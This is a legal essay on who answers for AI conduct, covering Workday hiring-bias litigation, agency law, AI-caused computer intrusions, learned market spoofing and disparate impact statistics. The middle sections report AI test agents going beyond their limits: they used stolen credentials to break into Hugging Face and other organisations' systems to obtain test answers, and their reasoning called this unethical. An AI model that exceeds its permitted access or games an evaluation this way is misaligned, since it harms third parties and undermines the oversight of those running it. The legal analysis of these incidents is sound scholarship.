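Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software in that period. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, overstates the size of the collective by describing it as "aggregating approximately 1.1 billion processed applications". The figure is Workday's count of rejected applications, and Lin noted that it does not account for the limits on who can join. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin later added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired, and approved a plan for notifying people in December 2025.

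In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. Workday asked for permission to appeal the ruling immediately, but Lin refused, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

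In June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that a legal agent could be liable only if its customer was. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she followed *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes a legal agent directly liable for its own conduct. An applicant therefore does not have to win a case against each employer first. Lin also held that the state's law could apply to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. At a hearing she had warned Workday that its own reasoning would expose it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", as Law360 reported in *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

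The applicants had less success getting evidence. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) recounts that in May the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controls the data, which under its contracts belongs to the employers. In July the court added that Workday does not possess the data either, even though it is stored on Workday's servers, because it is in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool secret, since its lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice.

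Workday is now using these gaps. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for broader class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

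No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and told HR Dive that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability.

### Is a vendor really a legal agent?

Lin's test depends on which function the employer delegated, but a higher court might apply the general law of agency more strictly. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* that when Congress leaves a common-law term undefined, the term keeps its common-law meaning. The usual source for the meaning of "agent" is section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that courts often follow. Chang divides that section's definition into four elements.

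First, the principal, here the employer, must show that it wants the other party to act for it, which it does by signing a contract with the vendor and uploading its vacancies. Second, the other party must act on the principal's behalf. Chang considers this uncontested because the screening serves the employer's hiring, but Workday might reply that a company selling the same software to more than 11,500 organisations is acting for itself. Third, the legal agent must agree to act, which a vendor can do just by doing the screening.

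The remaining element, that the legal agent must be subject to the principal's control, is by far the hardest to show. A principal normally gives instructions and can check whether the legal agent has followed them, but an employer cannot read the vendor's formula or watch it run. A vendor can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor rather than a legal agent, because its customers do not direct it.

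The 2024 order makes the difficulty worse. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours had refused to hold individual supervisors liable as their employer's agents, partly because employers already control their staff's conduct. Lin distinguished Workday because its customers did not appear to have tight control over its tools, so making it liable would add a check. But that lack of control is also evidence that the vendor is not its customers' legal agent, even though it is a good reason to hold the vendor liable.

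Chang answers that the law requires a right of control, which a principal can hold without using it. According to the Restatement's comments, someone can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgement. A client, for example, does not tell a barrister how to phrase each question in cross-examination. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results, and overrule the software in individual cases. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps these powers but gives up the screening itself.

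This is a good reply to the claim that a secret formula alone rules out agency. The list of powers is less convincing, because anyone can cancel a spreadsheet subscription or ignore what a spreadsheet shows. A better way to tell a legal agent from a supplier is whether the principal can give it instructions during the work. A vendor would look like a legal agent if an employer could tell it to stop marking people down for career gaps, and more like a contractor if it refused all such requests. This test would give vendors a legal reason to allow their customers less influence over the software.

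Chang would decide whether a vendor is the employer's legal agent by how much its output influences the decision. A vendor whose software rejects people automatically would be an agent, while one that supplies a searchable database would not. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status would depend on whether recruiters really consider them or approve nearly all of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would not be an agent, because it never agreed to act for the employer who uses them.

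Workday also argued to Lin that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but not the agents themselves. She found that this contradicted the statutes' wording. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must no longer defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, Workday challenged the age claims on that basis. Chang expects defendants to challenge the agency theory in the same way, but notes that the theory rests on the statute's text. Chang also doubts that liability would ruin the software industry, since staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades, and a vendor can agree with its customers in advance who pays.

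Workday's factual argument from November is more dangerous to the applicants' case. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it only supplies software, while each employer configures the tools and has its own recruiters decide whom to reject. If so, a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent, which nobody could afford to do for thousands of vacancies.

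California has made this question easier to answer under its own law. Its October 2025 regulations define an employer's agent, without mentioning control, as anyone acting on the employer's behalf "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system.

### Other ways to choose who answers

The European Court of Justice reached a similar result by interpreting the word "decision" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. After a lender refused someone in Germany a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA outlined its method and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied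 information and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, even though only the bureau understood it. Article 22 is a tool rule because it covers only automated decisions, but the same reasoning would suit a decision rule. The court's approach shares a weakness with Chang's test, because someone must find out how heavily each lender relies on the score.

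*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was much simpler. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket. Another page of the website said he could not. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The ruling binds no other court, but few would probably disagree with it. Moffatt did not need to know who had built the chatbot, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

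Two American cases about tenants show that liability can depend heavily on who chose the software's settings. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move her disabled son into her flat in Connecticut. The building's manager refused after CoreLogic's screening program reported a disqualifying criminal record, which was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act, because landlords chose which records should count and made the final decision. The plaintiffs appealed, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

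The same business, renamed SafeRent, also sold landlords a score it calculated with its own formula. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, applicants in Massachusetts alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who paid with housing vouchers. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and SafeRent settled it in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting liability. A vendor that reads these cases together might turn its own choices into settings customers can select, even if most customers never change the defaults.

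California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October. Under AB 316, a company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not foresee it, or shares the fault with someone else, so a vendor can blame the employer that used its system.

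The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for physical harm. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a defective component caused the harm, the victim can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the finished product's maker. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can turn to the importer. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. These rules solve many of the problems in *Mobley*, but only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. They do not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so they do not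 help a job applicant.

Traffic law had to change because it assumed that every car had a driver. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because the car had no driver to give it to. Texas had dealt with this in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. Since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice of non-compliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department.

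### What judges can fix

Judges can deal on their own with a company that blames its software, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. They can also reach a vendor if the statute contains a broad enough word, such as "agent" or "decision". But leaving the question to the courts is slow. Almost four years after Mobley sued Workday, no appeals court has ruled on whether such a vendor can be a legal agent. A legislature could settle the question in one sentence by making anyone who performs an employer's hiring functions responsible for their own part in them, as California's regulation nearly does. This would still regulate the decision rather than the tool, because it would apply equally to a recruitment firm that reads CVs on paper.

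Courts have far weaker grounds for holding the developer of the underlying model liable, because it did no screening for any employer and may have a contract only with the vendor. Legislatures probably should not fill this gap for hiring. The vendor and the employer know more about the job and can test the finished product, so a duty on the developer might add little except another defendant. Such a duty is easier to justify when a model has a flaw that no vendor could find or repair.

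Legislation is most needed to make evidence available. In *Mobley* the applicants can sue Workday, which wrote the software, but hundreds of employers own the data that might prove their case. The 2026 rulings on that data depended on Workday's contracts, and other vendors can write similar ones. A statute could require whoever screens applicants to keep the results and produce them in court, whatever the contracts say about who owns them.

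## Rules that depend on intention or reasonable care

Derek Mobley's lawyers have a company to sue but lack much of the data they need. Nearly the opposite problem arose in July 2026, after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in and later published a detailed account of it, but lawyers still disagree about whether anyone broke the main American law against hacking. That law requires intention, and no person seems to have intended the break-in.

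American lawyers usually describe mental elements using four terms from the Model Penal Code of 1962. Someone acts purposely if they aim at a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial risk, and negligently if they overlook a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Negligence is the only one of the four that does not depend on the person's actual state of mind.

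Requiring intention makes sense because few people would want to prosecute someone who mistypes a web address and ends up in a private database, even though that person has entered a computer without permission. The requirement also used to cause prosecutors little difficulty, because people don't spend a weekend working through a company's servers by accident. An AI agent, however, can do that without anybody intending it.

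### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally prevent such attacks. The models inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, probably held the answers to the test, and they broke in to get them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to access Hugging Face. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only after Hugging Face announced it.

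Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that several of its Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, word by word

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" commits one of its offences. That includes individuals and companies, so OpenAI could be a defendant, but an AI model, which is neither, could not. Because a company has no mind, courts attribute to it what its employees thought and did in the course of their work. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to combine the thoughts of several employees into an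 intention that none of them had.

The models used stolen credentials to enter systems that Hugging Face had closed to outsiders, so "without authorization" is easy to establish. Authorization is harder to judge when a customer gives the agent access. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) describes a case in which Amazon sued Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent logged into Amazon accounts on behalf of their owners. A judge granted Amazon an injunction in March, reasoning that the customer's permission is not Amazon's, but an appeals court put the injunction on hold.

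That leaves "intentionally". The table sets out the four offences in the Act that come closest to the Hugging Face case.

| Provision | Forbidden act | Result | Mental element for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally entering a computer without authorisation | Obtaining information | None |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands | Damage | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally entering a computer without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness |
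| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally entering a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss | None |

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think there is a plausible case under the recklessness offence against a company in OpenAI's position, because it ran a highly capable model, told it to exploit software flaws and deliberately removed its safeguards. They cite two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let car owners sue over a remote software update that had damaged their cars' electronics.

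Even the recklessness offence requires intentional access. As Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, puts it, there is no such thing as negligently hacking someone. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, the Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken and careless entry. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update, so both cases concern unexpected damage after deliberate access. These precedents do not help with the OpenAI case, because there the access itself was unexpected.

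Some commentators attribute the intention to the model, which was trying to get into Hugging Face. Independent investigators at METR, a research nonprofit, found agents whose written reasoning called their conduct "out of scope and unethical", according to the complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But a prosecutor can use the model's state of mind only if the law attributes it to somebody who can stand trial. The approach would also produce odd results in Anthropic's case. A model that has been told it is offline may mistake a real company for part of the exercise, so a developer would have a better defence if its model were more misinformed.

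Companies are liable for employees who break the law while doing their jobs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Voss cites, explains that this rule does not apply to models because they are not employees. He gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The models behaved more like the rough bouncer, since they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set by means it had forbidden, so OpenAI would probably have been liable if they had been employees.

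A prosecutor might instead try to prove wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI should have expected trouble. In May it had co-authored the paper describing the test, ExploitGym. In the paper's experiments, one of OpenAI's models captured 210 of the hidden files that mark a successful attack, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. With OpenAI's normal filters on, every attempted attack failed. These results show that the company knew its models looked for unassigned routes and had a way to stop them, but not that anyone at OpenAI believed the models would attack another company.

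OpenAI's defenders compare the test to a crash test, in which engineers remove a car's brakes without committing a crime. The comparison is fair about motive, but it gives less support to the claim that OpenAI took reasonable care, because a car company that ran crash tests beside a public road would have to explain why it chose that site.

A conviction therefore seems unlikely on present evidence. The Act doesn't offer Hugging Face an easier civil claim either, because its private right to sue depends on a violation, which also requires intention. The same subsection excludes suits over the negligent design of software.

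The mental element also affects what companies choose to find out. A laboratory that monitors its agents closely will discover break-ins, and if it continues the same tests, prosecutors can argue that it knew more would follow. One that monitors badly stays ignorant, and the doctrine of wilful blindness applies only if it avoided the truth on purpose. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risks considered, because such a record can defeat an accusation of recklessness. This is sensible advice, but it also rewards companies for documenting their decisions well.

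### The same facts under British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. Section 3 also defines doing an act to include "causing an act to be done", which might cover someone who starts an agent.

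HSF Kramer doubts that it goes that far, because the recklessness in section 3 concerns the harm that a deliberate act might do. It would not seem to cover an operator who did not know there would be any act against someone else's computer. The firm adds that no court has decided whether an organisation is liable for an AI agent as it would be for an employee. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the legislation, raising the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

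Such an offence would probably have to be a tool rule. People can use almost any computer to cause cyber harm, so Parliament would need to specify which systems the offence covered and what precautions it required.

### California's lawsuits

Two lawsuits in San Francisco try to overcome this difficulty. The legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. The words "causes to be accessed" fit an AI agent better than anything in the federal Act, but a court must still find that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following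 Hugging Face hack*. LASST also cites AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously but does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

LASST was not the victim, so it must show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief people about the incident. It is seeking an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

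California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that the public shares. Neither requires the state to prove that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. A practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

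Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight although it knew they were dangerous, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says the company broke its own internal policies while telling the public that it kept such tests under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were already misusing other parties' resources. The difference between ignoring and missing those signs could decide a prosecution for hacking, but it matters much less in Bonta's case. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material.

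California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting the individual communications in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

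OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesperson said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. By early December, news outlets had reported neither a ruling nor a formal answer from OpenAI.

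Public nuisance still has a mental element. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes because they had known it was hazardous. The state will probably have to prove similar knowledge about OpenAI's tests, but knowledge of a danger is far easier to prove than an intention to hack. The doctrine's vagueness is a greater risk to the state's case. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids, partly because it feared that courts would end up making policy for whole industries. A judge asked to supervise how a laboratory tests AI may have the same worry.

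### Orders that a trader means to cancel

The forbidden act is easy to recognise in the Hugging Face case, but some decision rules forbid an act that is wrong only because of the intention behind it. One example is *spoofing*, which means placing orders on a market while intending to cancel them.

Suppose copper trades at $4.00 and a trader wants to sell five contracts at $4.01. He places that order, then adds several large orders to buy at just below the market price. Other traders see what looks like a surge in demand and raise their bids, and one of them buys his five contracts. He cancels the large orders before anyone can fill them. Then he does the same in reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price.

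Congress banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Without the intent requirement, the ban would also cover traders who place an order and later change their mind, which is lawful. High-speed traders lawfully cancel most of their orders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to violate it.

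Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted under the US anti-spoofing law. In 2011 he had used spoofing software to make about $1.4 million in ten weeks. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his conviction and three-year sentence. He argued that the law was too vague to distinguish him from other fast traders, but the evidence of his intention was strong. The software's programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to fill them. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 per cent of his small orders but 0.08 per cent of his large ones.

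A firm might train a trading system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for profit in a simulated market and never mentioning decoys. The system could plausibly end up manipulating the market. In *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?*, Takanobu Mizuta (2020) let a learning program trade in an artificial market, and it learned manipulation as its best strategy, although he had not built it to do so.

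If such a system learned Coscia's pattern, a prosecutor could still produce the fill rates. But in Coscia's trial those figures supported an inference about the intent of the man who had commissioned the software. Here nobody would have asked for a decoy, and a programmer would truthfully testify that the instruction was to make money. If somebody at the firm saw the fill rates and left the system running, a jury could then infer that the firm wanted the orders cancelled. The ban on spoofing might therefore work against a learned system once the firm understood what it was doing, but profits made before then would be hard to recover.

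Other rules cover part of this gap. The commission can pursue reckless use of a manipulative device, and firms registered with it must supervise their trading diligently. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation goes further by treating an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Regulators can apply that test to a learned system without having to establish anyone's intent.

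### Whose knowledge counts

When a rule depends on a state of mind, the simplest way to apply it to a program is to examine the programmer's state of mind. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract case. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange almost without orders, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

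No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, because the programs had traded with each other. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known and believed between writing the program and the trades. He had set ten bitcoins per ether as a fallback price in case market data ran out, but had not expected anyone to buy at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he believed such a trader would have spotted the error at once.

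The majority's method suits programs that do exactly what their programmers wrote, as B2C2's did. It would also support Coscia's conviction. When a system learns its own strategy, the programmer has little in mind beyond the goal and some hopes about how the system will pursue it. At OpenAI, the programmers had in mind rules against the conduct that followed. Lord Mance's question works better in such cases because a court can answer it from the circumstances.

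### Standards that ignore the mind

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School reach a similar conclusion for AI in general. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose two ways for the law to handle AI programs' lack of intentions. It can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, such as negligence or strict liability. Their underlying principle is that replacing a person with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

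This argument is persuasive for compensation. Hugging Face could already sue OpenAI for negligence, although American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses. It has not sued, and its chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The argument is weaker for punishment, because a presumption about foreseeable consequences would let a court convict an engineer who honestly failed to foresee a break-in, which is close to imprisoning people for carelessness.

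An objective rule also needs a good description of the forbidden conduct. A ban on placing orders that are rarely filled would catch honest market makers, who constantly cancel orders as prices move. A regulator could instead target large orders that are repeatedly cancelled just after a small order on the opposite side is filled. But if the regulator set the limit as an exact ratio, a system trained for profit might learn to stay just within it.

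Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not treat AI and people differently when they do the same work. A human driver who injures someone is usually liable only for negligence, whereas the maker of a driverless car may be strictly liable for a defect. Abbott would judge the car's driving by the standard of negligence too, once its maker has shown that it is safer than a reasonable person, so that the law does not discourage the safer option. As such cars become common, the standard would rise to what a reasonable robot would do, and human drivers would also have to meet it.

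The Hugging Face case looks simple if courts judge the act rather than the design, because no competent security tester would break into another company to copy the answers to a test. The comparison with a reasonable robot is more troublesome. OpenAI says that every major laboratory has found the same problem, which would begin to sound like a defence if the standard were the behaviour of an average frontier model. To reject that defence, courts would have to find the whole industry careless, as they have long held an industry can be.

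### Defining intention for an algorithm

Hal Ashton, a computer scientist, would rather keep the intention requirement and define intention so that an investigator can test an algorithm for it. His *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) draws on English and American criminal law. Roughly, an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could foresee that its action would cause the result, and aimed at that result. It also intends whatever it brings about as a means to its aim. *Oblique* intent covers side effects that it does not aim at but that are almost certain to follow. *Ulterior* intent covers an act done in order to bring about something later, and the ban on spoofing requires this kind of intent.

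Ashton's purpose is partly preventive. A firm that gives a learning system a broad goal can forbid intentional spoofing only if somebody can define what that means for the system. His definitions also suggest an experiment that nobody could run on Coscia. An investigator could rerun the trading system in a simulator that forbids cancellations. If it stopped placing large orders, that would be good evidence that it had placed the earlier ones in order to cancel them.

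Investigators can also read a language model's written reasoning, as METR did. This evidence is less reliable, since the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Written reasoning would also become less common if developers learned that prosecutors were reading it. A definition of this sort settles only whether the algorithm had the intention, so a legislature would still need to decide that its owner is responsible for it. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered punishing the AI itself instead and concluded that this would require enormous changes to the law for little benefit.

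### "If committed by a human"

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate large AI developers, already avoid this problem in how they define the catastrophes that developers must plan for. The definitions include conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents are becoming subjects of law in practice, and cites this clause as an example. In his view, they either comply with the law or violate it, whether or not anyone recognises them as legal persons.

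The drafters thereby avoided deciding whether a model can intend anything, but the clause is ambiguous. Theft requires a dishonest or wrongful intention, so an investigator has to know what the imaginary human intended. A human who moved money out of the wrong account after misreading an instruction would not be a thief. To tell whether a model had made the same mistake, the investigator would have to infer a state of mind from its behaviour, perhaps with a definition like Ashton's. California's SB 53 avoids this problem for hacking by listing a cyberattack separately, without the comparison with a human. An earlier version of the New York bill was broader, covering any crime in the state's penal law that requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence.

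The clause describes only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. It does not make a developer liable for theft, and it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

A legislature could still apply the idea to computer misuse by making whoever runs an AI agent pay for any unauthorised entry that would have been an offence if an employee had done it deliberately, while reserving prison for people with a guilty mind. Such a rule would mention AI, but a company would have no more responsibility under it than it already has when its employees hack someone in the course of their work.

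## Measuring discrimination by its results in hiring and lending

Disparate impact, the outcome rule that lets applicants challenge unequal results without proving intent, dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required anyone hired or transferred into its better jobs to have a high school education and pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements had little to do with doing those jobs well, and they excluded Black workers far more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that the company had still broken the law.

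A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, so an AI system's lack of intentions is no obstacle to one. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

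### Comparing selection rates

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a screening program passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's pass rate is 21 per cent and the men's is 30 per cent, a ratio of 0.70. That is below the four-fifths guideline from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978.

The ratio does not show whether the gap could be an accident. Statisticians check this by dividing the gap by the amount of variation they would expect from chance:

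z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the combined rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. In the example, p is 0.255 and z is about 4.6. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, a gap this large would arise about four times in a million. Courts generally become suspicious when z exceeds two or three, a threshold from a 1977 Supreme Court case about jury selection.

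The two tests can disagree, and how often they do depends on the number of applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 298,000 | 0.993 | 3.1 |

The employer with 20 applicants fails the four-fifths test, but luck could easily explain its result. The vendor with two million applicants has an almost perfect ratio, yet chance would produce a gap of that size about once in 500 times. No real selection method passes two groups at exactly the same rate, so a vendor of this size will nearly always fail a test of statistical significance. The gap is still not trivial, because 2,000 women miss out on an interview as a result, compared with 90 in the middle row.

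In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court faced a case like the one in the bottom row. Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. More than 98 per cent of Black officers and 99 per cent of white officers passed, so the ratio of their pass rates was about 0.99. But Black officers failed roughly four times as often, and there were enough tests over eight years to rule out chance. The court held that the officers did not have to show that the gap was large as well as statistically significant. Some other courts do consider the size of the gap. For AI systems that screen millions of people, a sensible rule would require both a minimum gap and statistical significance, and would compare rejection rates as well as pass rates.

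Employers also need to know which decision to measure. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state agency could not excuse an exam that failed too many Black candidates by promoting a higher share of the Black candidates who passed. An employer whose software ranks women too low is therefore liable for that stage even if its recruiters later hire enough women to close the gap. The statute lets claimants challenge a process as a whole if they can show that its parts can't be separated, which should help them when nobody can tell which part of a neural network caused the disparity.

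### Justifying the practice

An employer can defend unequal results by showing that its selection method picks better workers. The Uniform Guidelines describe several ways to validate a method. The most direct way to validate a scored test is to compare people's scores with how well they later did the job.

An employer that uses a hiring model already has much of this defence, because the developer trained the model to predict something the employer wants. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained the problem in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). Suppose an employer wants staff who stay for several years, and its model learns that people with career gaps tend to leave sooner. The model gives these people lower scores, and more of them are women than men. If the prediction is accurate and the employer has a good reason to care about turnover, a court may well accept the defence. *Resetting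 Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz for the same worry, that a model uses a stand-in for sex or race precisely because the stand-in helps predict the employer's legitimate goal.

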